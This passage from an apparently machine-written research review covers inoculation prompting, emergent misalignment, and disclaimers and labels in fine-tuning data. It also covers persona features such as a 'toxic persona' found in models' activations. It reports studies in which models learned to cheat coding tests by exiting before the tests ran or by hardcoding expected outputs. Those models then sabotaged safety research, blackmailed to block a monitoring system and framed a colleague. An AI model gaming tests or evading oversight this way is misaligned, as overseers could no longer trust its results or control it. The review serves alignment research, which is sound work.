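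An adapter contains no sentence that a model could read as a reason. In the setups with emergent misalignment, it may have made the model act as a malicious character, which could explain the training replies. But in that case, the character's presence during training protects the model, without any explanation of why it is there. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaced the worded instruction with a label learned by training. The label worked on cheating in code for two of three models but failed on sycophancy and harassment, so replacing the words with a label does not always work.

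Adapters also left far fewer triggers than inoculation prompts did, presumably because there is no sentence for a later prompt to resemble. That resemblance may depend more on a prompt's effect on the model's internal state than on its wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5 models, this effect was a better predictor than the prompt's text of whether the prompt would bring back a suppressed behaviour.

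### Protection with a higher loss

The surprise explanation is also weak when a method protects a model while making the training data harder to predict. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector was the average activation on evil replies minus the average on harmless ones.

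In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on cruel advice, such as recommending gaslighting to a user who asks how to make people more open-minded. After training, its answers scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil with no intervention, 31.6 with inoculation prompting and 33.3 with steering. Prompts made of random sentences or neutral instructions left about 95% of the trait in place. Prompts that called for flattery removed a third of it on average, but scores for individual prompts ranged from 12.1 to 84.0.

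The inoculation prompts lowered the loss on the cruel advice, as the surprise explanation requires. Steering could raise the loss, even at strengths that protected the model. So lowering the loss cannot be the only way that supplying a trait during training keeps a model from learning it.

The exaggeration effect in Wichers and colleagues' formula could resolve this problem. As steering grows stronger, the loss first falls because the model's cruelty gets closer to that of the data. Once the model is crueller than the data, the loss rises again and training pushes the model to be less cruel. Grant and colleagues found that the loss along the steering direction does have a minimum where the push on the trait reverses. On this account, the push depends on the difference between the trait in the model and the trait in the data, and the total loss is only a rough guide to that difference.

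Inoculation prompts reduced the push along the evil direction almost to zero. But when Grant and colleagues removed that part of the training signal altogether, inoculation prompting still protected the model about as well as before, so much of its effect must come from something else.

Some of inoculation prompting's effect comes from the particular prompt that frames the training examples. Most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared when Grant and colleagues tested the models with a system prompt not used in training. Using one prompt throughout training also protected much better than choosing one of three at random for each example. The sycophancy score averaged 5.6 with one prompt and was 41.1 with three, compared with 94.1 without inoculation. If the prompts elicit the trait about equally well, neither lower surprise nor explaining away predicts such a gap, but it would appear if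 the model tied the trait to a recognizable sentence.

### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

The experiments so far used fixed replies, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts and training rewards those that score well. Developers have the strongest reason to use inoculation here, because models often find ways to cheat that nobody showed them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When a system prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but Riché and colleagues report that misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

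Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. They then scored it on simulated conversations, on whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, and on whether it would frame a colleague. Cheating made the model more misaligned. With a prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to cheat scored about the same as models that never did.

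Jose and Stastny note, however, that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in a similar replication with other models.

Both explanations fit the successful cases. When the prompt permits cheating, a model that cheats is being obedient, so cheating no longer indicates bad character. The permission also makes the model more likely to cheat from the start, which leaves it less to learn. Jose and Stastny's training method compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. Once every attempt cheats successfully, the scores are equal and training stops reinforcing cheating. A prompt that brings the model to this point sooner should change the model less.

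A disadvantage of inoculation prompting is that it can increase cheating during training, because the prompt can lead a model to try bad strategies it would otherwise have ignored. *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification* (Azarbal et al., 2025) addresses this problem. As Riché and colleagues describe the method, the model writes its attempts under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, and training then pairs those attempts with a prompt that encourages it. The attempts contain much less of the trait than the encouraging prompt calls for, so the formula predicts that training will reduce the trait. The intent explanation makes the same prediction, because an assistant that behaves well when told to misbehave is probably a good one.

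Jose and Stastny's main experiment is a problem for both explanations. They tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating is acceptable, instead of permitting it in the prompt, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. After this training, the model spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debate, and approved of its own cheating solutions. They then ran the same reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt.

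The models trained on the documents became more misaligned than those that had never read them. Individual runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that cheated without the documents or a protective prompt. The documents should have helped if a model learns malice from cheating because it regards cheating as malicious. They should also have helped if protection comes from making cheating less surprising, since the models trained on them learned to cheat faster and more reliably.

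The new belief may have been shallow. Jose and Stastny argue that the documents failed to break the model's existing association between cheating and misalignment, and may have strengthened it. Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances did adopt those stances when they later learned to cheat. Synthetic documents could therefore create a new association but not override an old one.

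A more limited version of the surprise explanation is also possible. Developers remove an inoculation prompt or adapter after it has supplied the trait during training. The documents changed the model's own weights, so whatever made cheating more likely remained afterwards. This would explain why the documents did not protect the model, but not why they made it worse. Inoculation prompting still worked on the models trained on the documents, although one of the prompts that permitted cheating became unreliable.

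## Why a stated purpose can work where a warning label fails

In Jose and Stastny's experiments, prompts that permitted cheating protected the model, but documents approving of cheating didn't. Similarly, in earlier experiments, requests and instructions often protected the model, while warnings and disclaimers mostly failed. But the experimenters put their frames in different places and measured different outcomes. In the table, "probably" marks entries that assume the usual practice of computing loss only on the assistant's tokens in chat training and on every token in document training.

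| Study | Frame | Position | Does the loss count the frame? | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues; Dubiński and colleagues | A request for vulnerable code, with a legitimate purpose | User's message | Probably not | Repeating the content | Insecure code about as often as without the frame |
| The same | The same | The same | Probably not | Broad disposition | Almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
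| Tan and colleagues | "You always speak in Spanish" | Prompt | Probably not | Repeating the behaviour | Prevented |
| Enkhbayar | Warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | Around the code, inside the trained text | Yes | Repeating the content | Little or no reduction |
| Slocum and colleagues | A disclaimer | Top of each document | Probably | Believing a claim | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
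| Slocum and colleagues | A notice that the information is false | User's message or assistant's reply | Probably only in the reply | Believing a claim | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Slocum and colleagues | The false account and an instruction to pretend it is true | System prompt | Probably not | Believing a claim | Prevented |
| Penman | Notices that the contents are invented | Before and after each document | Probably | Believing a claim | Little or no reduction |

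Much of the conflict disappears when the same outcomes are compared. The educational requests did no better than Enkhbayar's warnings at stopping a model from writing insecure code. They look more successful because the experimenters also asked those models about wishes and money, which Enkhbayar did not. A model trained on code marked "DO NOT USE" might also answer such questions decently. An experimenter could test this by adding Enkhbayar's warnings to the replies in the insecure-code dataset, training GPT-4.1 on them and asking it the same questions.

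The instruction to speak Spanish prevented a narrow habit, while the warnings on code did not, but the models and tasks were too different for a close comparison. The evidence on beliefs is stronger, because Slocum and colleagues used the same claims throughout and found that an instruction to pretend worked far better than a disclaimer.

### What the frame reveals about the speaker

A request that states a purpose changes what the reply reveals about its writer, while a warning only comments on content that the model still learns to produce. If this difference is the important one, a stated purpose can protect a model's character without stopping it from repeating the content, as happened with the educational requests.

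But somebody who labels bad code "INSECURE" is being honest about it, so if this explanation is right, warnings should protect a model's character too. The experiment with GPT-4.1 would therefore also test this explanation, and if the model became broadly misaligned despite the warnings, that would be evidence against it.

The explanation already has difficulty with beliefs. Suppose a label says truthfully that somebody invented a document to make models believe a claim. The inventor would have written it whether or not the claim happened to be true, so

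$$\frac{P(\text{document} \mid \text{claim true, label})}{P(\text{document} \mid \text{claim false, label})} \approx 1$$

and a careful reader's opinion of the claim should stay where it was. The disclaimer explains away the document just as a classroom request explains away the insecure code. Llama could even identify the labelled documents as false when asked, yet training on them still made it believe the plausible claims. The disclaimers gave a good enough reason to disregard the documents, and training did not make use of it.

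### Where the frame stands

Another possibility is that a model ties the behaviour to a frame in the prompt, but learns to write a frame that appears inside the text. It can then supply that frame itself at test time, as Enkhbayar's model did by adding a warning to every output. If the request is masked during training, the model does not learn to write it, so behaviour tied to the request should mostly appear only when a user asks.

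The position of a notice explains much less about beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' notice did not reduce belief in plausible claims, whether it appeared in the user's message or the assistant's reply.

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides better evidence that a prompt can absorb a belief. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag, so that researchers could test models under false beliefs without fine-tuning a new model for each one. They had other models invent about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas and write documents that took each fact for granted. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the documents, placing a system prompt with the relevant fact in the tag before each document and computing the loss only on the document.

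At test time, Sutradhar and Roger used the tag to present a false fact that had not appeared in training. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and the model never cited the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Part of this increase comes from the model citing the prompt less often. In a smaller test, the original model acted on the tagged fact 30% of the time but usually cited the prompt as the source. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, it acted on the fact 57% of the time, and did so without citing the prompt 32% of the time.

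The tagged beliefs were also weaker than ordinary implanted ones. Models gave them up more readily when a user objected. They still used them in cause-and-effect questions and rough estimates nearly as often as models trained on one particular fact did, except for claims about events after the model's training cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the model's internal activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were no more prominent for a tagged falsehood than for a true fact. This is some evidence that the model was not just playing along, but a model could also learn to follow the tag without checking whether its contents were true.

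The most useful result for comparing frames came from varying the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. With the false fact in the tag, three learning rates produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. At the lowest rate, belief without the tag stayed at its level from before training. At twice and four times that rate, the model also believed the fact when the tag was absent. The same frame in the same position could therefore confine the belief to tagged text or let it spread, depending on the learning rate.

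This might explain part of the difference from Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers, which did not stop models from adopting plausible false claims even when the disclaimers summarized the false account. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents for each claim, while Sutradhar and Roger's main model was trained on at most about 500. Sutradhar and Roger also mixed in ordinary instructions that had an empty tag or no tag, paired with the original model's answers. These examples taught the model to behave as before when the tag held no fact.

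Their tag did not tell the model to pretend, so a prompt can confine a false belief without that instruction. This supports the suggestion that Slocum and colleagues' role-play chats worked because the system prompt contained the false account, which left the model less to learn in its weights. But the instruction to pretend may still have had an effect in those chats, which involved much heavier training.

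### Whether earlier training made the label useful

A disclaimer may also fail because the model has never learned to treat that kind of label as a guide to other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave each of 4,000 famous people a random alias. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, so "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz was Cleopatra. One tag marked reliable definitions and another marked unreliable ones, but both were random six-character strings that were initially meaningless.

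They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia, in two stages.

1. The model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases, as separate examples. After a reliable definition of xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. After an unreliable definition of another alias as Socrates, the answers described somebody else. The model could learn from this which tag helped to predict the answers.
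2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases for new people, without any questions or answers. A third of these definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a new tag that the model had never seen. This time all of them were correct.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new people, the model answered more accurately if a person's definition had carried the reliable tag. They describe the difference, averaged over 20 runs, as small but significant. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, accuracy was lower overall but the gap between the tags was larger.

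Within each stage, the model's loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so it had learned to predict both kinds of text about equally well. Yet it learned more from one kind than the other. This is strong evidence against the simple content view, because the label changed what the model learned from a statement without making the statement harder to predict. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model would learn later.

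The tag had an effect only when it was informative. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the reliable tag came with a correct definition in the first stage. At 50%, the tag made no difference, and its effect grew as it became more reliable. At 95%, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the wrong definitions.

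The effect became noticeable in Pythia models at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and, weakly, in a small network trained from scratch on number puzzles. But when the name came before the alias, the model did badly on direct questions about aliases and the tags made no difference.

On the direct questions, the model did better with definitions carrying the new tag from the second stage than with those carrying the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained on everything in a single stage. The model may have learned mainly to discount definitions with the unreliable tag. If so, the result is encouraging for warning labels, which only need to make a model learn less from the text they mark.

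They also skipped the first stage and used words that already have a meaning, "is" and "is not", as the tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly about the alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. What a model already knows about denial may therefore reduce simple recall of a claim without stopping the model from using it elsewhere.

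### How a tag could change learning

A single training step on a definition $d$ changes the log-probability of the correct answer $a$ to a related question by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(a) \approx \eta\, \nabla \log p(d) \cdot \nabla \log p(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla$ gives the direction in the weights that would raise each probability fastest. If the two directions are similar, learning the definition also helps with the question. If they are unrelated, the model can learn to predict the definition and become no better at answering.

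Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, before the second stage began, these directions were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag. The effect also weakened as they used larger batches of examples for each step, as they expected if random variation between small batches encourages similar directions. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything, so they do not claim to have established the cause.

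A model might instead store every definition equally well and later ignore those with the unreliable tag. In the standard word order, however, a linear probe could not recover a definition's tag from the model's activations on a test question. That makes it less likely that the model checks the tag when it answers, although it might have learned to retrieve only what it stored under the reliable tag.

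Most disclaimers lack this kind of preparation. Slocum and colleagues gave their model labelled documents but no answers showing that it should disregard the contents. Penman's simpler successful method included such answers. An experimenter could first train a model on disclaimed documents together with answers that reject their claims, then train it on a second set of disclaimed documents without answers. If usefulness is what matters, the model should believe the second set's claims less than it would have without the first stage.

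Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a related effect in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their training data described 60 fictitious chatbots, attributing each description to "TechNews" or "BusinessNews", which contradicted each other. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the sources. They tested the model on the other 20.

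| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave TechNews's description at test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was 75% reliable, a model that merely copied the frequencies in its data would have followed it 75% of the time. GPT-3 followed it 92% of the time, so it seems to have learned which source to prefer. But Berglund and colleagues asked the model only to recall the description. Their tests of whether it would behave as the more reliable source described were inconclusive. In their other experiments, models also recalled descriptions more easily than they acted on them, so a label that affects what a model recalls may not affect how it behaves.

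It is unclear how far such preparation would carry over to unfamiliar text. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes a method for training a model so that later fine-tuning on a passage has the effect of putting the passage in the prompt. In one example, a model prepared this way answered a question correctly after fine-tuning on the relevant passage, while the unprepared model did not. However, preparing the model on Wikipedia text brought little or no improvement on a separate set of reading questions. A model trained to follow one kind of label may therefore need further training to follow another.

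Usefulness may also explain why instructions work better than disclaimers. Developers train chat models on many examples where the prompt determines the right reply, so an instruction already changes such a model's predictions. Tan and colleagues' Alice experiment fits this explanation well, since "You are Alice." began to protect the model only after earlier training had tied the name to German. The failed cipher prompt fits too, because the model had never learned to apply the prompt's rule.

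The same reasoning might explain why Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend did better than their long disclaimer, although both came with a summary of the false account. An instruction to pretend should make confident false statements more likely in a chat model's predictions, while a list of the false parts may make a correction more likely. Comparing the model's loss on the same documents under the two frames, before any training, would show whether its predictions differ this way.

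### Labels from the start of training

Developers can also make labels useful from the start of pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They automatically scored each sentence for toxicity and put a marker before it to show whether it was good or bad. In other runs, they labelled text for personal information or lines of Python code for poor style. They computed the loss on both the markers and the text. To generate text, they prompted the model with the good marker.

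The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with the markers, a reduction of about 92%. Korbak and colleagues also tried removing the bad text, but this gave cleaner results than the markers only for Python style. Models trained with the markers did about as well as ordinary ones on standard language tasks. Introducing the markers only in later fine-tuning was much less effective against toxicity, even with 1.6 billion tokens.

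These scores come from text the models wrote after a good marker. They show that the models tied toxic text to the bad marker, as the frame view would predict, not that the models had failed to learn how to produce it. The experiment also shows that a label can work inside the trained text, so position alone cannot explain why Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers failed.

A likely difference is that the data in Korbak and colleagues' experiment contained many good sentences, which showed the model what to write instead. Slocum and colleagues mixed their documents with ordinary web pages, presumably few of which covered whether Roman concrete absorbs methane, so the model had only the false account to draw on when the disclaimer was gone. But it had already been trained on a great deal of text about gravity, which may be why disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims but not in plausible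 ones.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied labels to a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, by inserting a special tag into the training data to mark potentially harmful passages. When the model generates text, a search method chooses words that make the tag unlikely to come next. This works only if the model has learned to predict the tag, so the tag must be included in the training loss rather than masked.

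Maini and colleagues reduced the success rate of attempts to draw out harmful text from 38.8% to 8.4% with their full method. These figures do not show how much the tag contributed, because they also filtered the data, added conversations where an assistant refuses harmful requests, and turned harmful material into moral lessons.

The researchers had a model rewrite the harmful text, producing a corpus of about 100 billion tokens. They instructed it to put disclaimers before sensitive ideas and also to make every sentence safe when read by itself, so that safety did not depend on the disclaimers. In one example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. If a model trained on this conversation repeats one sentence without the surrounding context, that sentence is still harmless.

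Whether labels still influence a finished chat model is less certain. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, existing models trained with source information such as web addresses are small proofs of concept without modern post-training. Maini and colleagues also report that if a model learns to link a tag with unsafe text only during fine-tuning, further fine-tuning on harmless data can break that link.

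## Does training change a represented character or spread by similarity?

If a model learns the stance behind its training text, fine-tuning should change whatever inside the model represents the speaker. The effects should appear on all sorts of prompts, because a person's character stays the same across subjects. If the model learns only the content, the effects should be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data and weaker on prompts that resemble it less. Researchers have looked for both patterns in emergently misaligned models by examining their activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes text.

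### Splitting activations into features

Much of this work uses sparse autoencoders, as Enkhbayar did. At a given layer, the activations for one token form a vector $x$ of up to several thousand numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. The autoencoder learns to rebuild $x$ from a much larger set of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how active the feature is (usually zero), and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most features inactive. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to its activations while it writes, and see how its answers change.

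The labels given to sparse autoencoder features need checking. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders in which one component stayed close to its random starting values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and no worse for targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data whose known features varied realistically in frequency, the best of four autoencoder designs recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. A feature with a plausible label may therefore not be a unit that the model uses, so steering experiments are better evidence than labels.

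### What changed inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong reply. Both kinds of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

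They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using the design that did best in Korznikov and colleagues' test. They then searched in three steps for the features behind the misalignment.

1. They ran 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
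3. They read the web pages and chats that activated these ten most strongly.

| Feature, with its rank in step 1 | Text that activates it |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona (10) | Quotations from morally questionable characters |
| Sarcastic advice (89) | Long passages of satirical bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire (31) | Reports of other people's sarcasm |
| Sarcasm in fiction (55) | Sarcastic remarks by characters |
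| "What not to do" (340) | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| Understatement (249) | Stories that play down serious events |
| Scathing review (269) | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| Three others (274, 401, 573) | Conflict in fan fiction, mixed narration, first-person prose |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with it, the model responded with a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives and wrote in the style of a comically evil character. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment. In the main comparison, the average rise in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model, including the one trained on insecure code, from every aligned one.

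Wang and colleagues also tested why training would activate this feature. When they steered the model with it before any fine-tuning, the loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the model more like this character. The earlier calculation about malicious and benign authors assumed that a model contains separable voices, and these experiments are the best evidence that a large model contains something like them.

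After fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This counts against Giordani's suggestion that fine-tuning erodes safety training, although the version without safety training scored 7% for misalignment even before fine-tuning.

### Bad advice as an insincere voice

Six of the ten features concern sarcasm or something close to it. The passages that most activate the sarcastic advice feature include a parody of a yoga class in which students fall on their necks, mock instructions for executives who want a hostile workplace, and a column that recommends solving global warming by ignoring it. In chats, requests for a piece in the style of The Onion strongly activate the sarcasm and satire feature.

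These features also rose on the training examples themselves. Wang and colleagues ranked all the features by the size of this rise, and sarcasm and satire came 45th, sarcasm in fiction 47th, and the toxic persona 58th. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the two sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate understatement. Models trained on the obviously wrong advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers.

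This makes sense if GPT-4o learned about advice from the web, where someone who says never to see a doctor is often joking. The model seems to represent obviously bad advice partly as an insincere voice, as the intent view would predict. But training on obviously wrong advice caused only slightly less misalignment than training on subtly wrong advice, and part of that difference may come from the grading, which classed absurd but harmless answers as incoherent.

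### The same features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. In all four, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and uncensored "jailbreak" characters rose. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

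Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 per model for steering, favouring those with labels such as mockery and manipulation, and one in five caused misalignment. The strongest, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In three of the models, they also steered with random features from among those that had changed most. These caused misalignment in an average of 0.2% of answers or fewer, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. So the labels carried information about what the features do, although Korznikov and colleagues raise doubts about such labels in general.

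Fine-tuning a model on text that activates a persona feature does not necessarily teach it the persona. For three of the features, Vetter and colleagues collected web pages that activated them strongly, added a user's question to each page and fine-tuned models on the results. At most 5% of the models' answers were misaligned, and many became incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these, models gave misaligned answers up to about 11% of the time. Questions and answers inspired by random pages had less effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. Chat-style answers may do this more efficiently than web pages because the speaker is already an assistant.

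The fall in the assistant-identity features also fits the account in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment (2026)*, which describes emergent misalignment as a breakdown of the aligned character rather than the adoption of a coherent evil one. Vetter and colleagues could largely reverse misalignment by strengthening one kind of feature or weakening another. In Llama, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut the rate of misaligned answers after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, weakening a feature for megalomaniacal declarations brought the rate close to 1%. Both accounts involve a represented character, but the breakdown account doesn't require the model to have found a malicious speaker in the data.

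### Misalignment that fades with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured how far each prompt was from the training data inside the original model, before any fine-tuning:

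$$\text{distance}(h) = 1 - \frac{h \cdot \mu}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert \mu \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the activation vector for the test prompt and $\mu$ is the average vector for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the prompts near the training data were not simply ones that invite bad answers from any model.

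The correlation is much weaker than −0.73 for single prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages with distance, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the trend is roughly linear and the remaining variation is random, a correlation of about −0.23 for single prompts would become −0.73 in groups of 20. Distance would then account for about 5% of the differences between individual answers. They also report results from the best layer for each combination, although many other layers showed the same trend.

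Open-ended prompts are another complication because they leave more room for a harmful answer and also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets, which make up eight of the 12 combinations. The insecure-code results do not have this problem.

Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data but kept its substance. In the aesthetic dataset, for example, the assistant's fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became the text returned by a Python function. Across the datasets, the code versions caused on average about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. This fits the distance account because the test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks. The intent view can also explain it, since a string inside a function is much weaker evidence of the speaker's tastes than a direct answer to a question about them.

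### Whether misalignment has one direction

Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same internal direction of misalignment. Li and colleagues found that this held only when the datasets had similar formats. The table gives the cosine similarity between the directions in different fine-tuned versions of the same model. A value of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

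| Original model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

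These figures seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature rose after training on both advice and code. But each of Li and colleagues' directions includes everything that distinguishes a model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones, such as their subject and style. If two directions share a persona component of length 1, and each also has an unrelated component of length 3, their similarity is only $1/(1+3^2) = 0.1$.

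A removal experiment is harder to reconcile with a shared persona. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced that to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If the two directions shared a harmful component, removing either one should have helped. This is a single result from a model with little misalignment to begin with. Wang and colleagues also studied a different model, GPT-4o, so the result does not show that their feature fails to transfer. Measuring persona features in Li and colleagues' models would be a more direct test.

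### Being told to act evil

Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with original models given an evil character by either a system prompt or eight examples of evil answers. They reasoned that if fine-tuning had simply switched on a general evil persona, both kinds of model should be evil on the same prompts. On a broader set of 2,000 prompts, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 with the system prompt and +0.43 with the examples.

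With the evil system prompt, the correlation differed greatly between models, which the average doesn't show. It was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, slightly stronger than Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. So in one of the four models, the prompt produced the pattern that Li and colleagues consider distinctive of fine-tuning.

Distance also failed to predict some changes that it should have predicted. Appending random tokens to a question could greatly change how evil the answers were, but the correlations with distance were only −0.06 to −0.12. Li and colleagues got correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' evil scores. This direction is not a simple measure of similarity. It predicts how malicious an answer will be, which is close to what the persona researchers were looking for, although it describes the original model's activations.

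### Character as a hidden variable

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues make the strongest claim for the persona side. They argue that fine-tuning changes the model's character, which affects its answers on every subject. They define character as a lasting disposition inside the model, and persona as its outward expression, which a prompt can bring out or suppress. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes instead that fine-tuning revises the model's estimate of what kind of author produced the data.

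To separate the effect of character from that of error, Su and colleagues had GPT-5 play an openly evil assistant and answer Wang and colleagues' questions about health, careers and cars. They fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on these answers, and other copies on the ordinary incorrect advice. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Training on the incorrect advice also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which hardly changed after training on the evil answers.

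This shows that broad misalignment does not require damage to a model's knowledge. But the models may still have learned content rather than a character. GPT-5's instructions called for open malice, so the evil answers, unlike the incorrect advice, contained malicious sentences for the models to copy. A fairer comparison would use the same answers with different reasons for them, as the educational control does.

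The near absence of misalignment after training on incorrect advice also conflicts with other results. The same kind of advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and Vetter and colleagues found 23% misaligned answers in the same Llama model after training it on different, subtly harmful medical advice. The scoring differed between these experiments, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Su and colleagues call their activation evidence correlational because they measured movement along an "evil" direction but did not test whether it caused the behaviour.

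### How both accounts could be right

A model can acquire a character and still express it more on some prompts than on others. A single linear layer, which turns a prompt's vector $h$ into an output $Wh$, shows how. Suppose that each of $n$ training examples pushes the output in the same direction $v$, such as the toxic persona. Training with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the weights by $\eta \sum_i v h_i^{\top}$, and the output for a new prompt changes by

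$$\Delta W\, h = \eta\, n\, (\mu \cdot h)\, v$$

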